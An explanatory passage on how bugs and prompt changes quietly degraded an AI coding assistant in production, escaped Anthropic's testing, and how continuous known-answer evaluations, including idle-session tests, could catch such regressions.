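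In 2026, Anthropic's evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problem. The bug that deleted reasoning got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug, and it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing before Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

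People outside the company can sometimes measure such changes too. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Such records contain no true labels, but they can show that an agent's behavior has changed.

After the first episode, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. After the second, it promised broader tests for every change to the system prompt and said that more of its staff would use exactly the version that customers get. The billing company could similarly send 200 questions with known answers through each of its servers every day. If one server's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, it would get about 20 more questions wrong on the first day. Some of the questions should continue a conversation that has been idle for more than an hour,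 because a test that only started new conversations would have missed the deleted reasoning.
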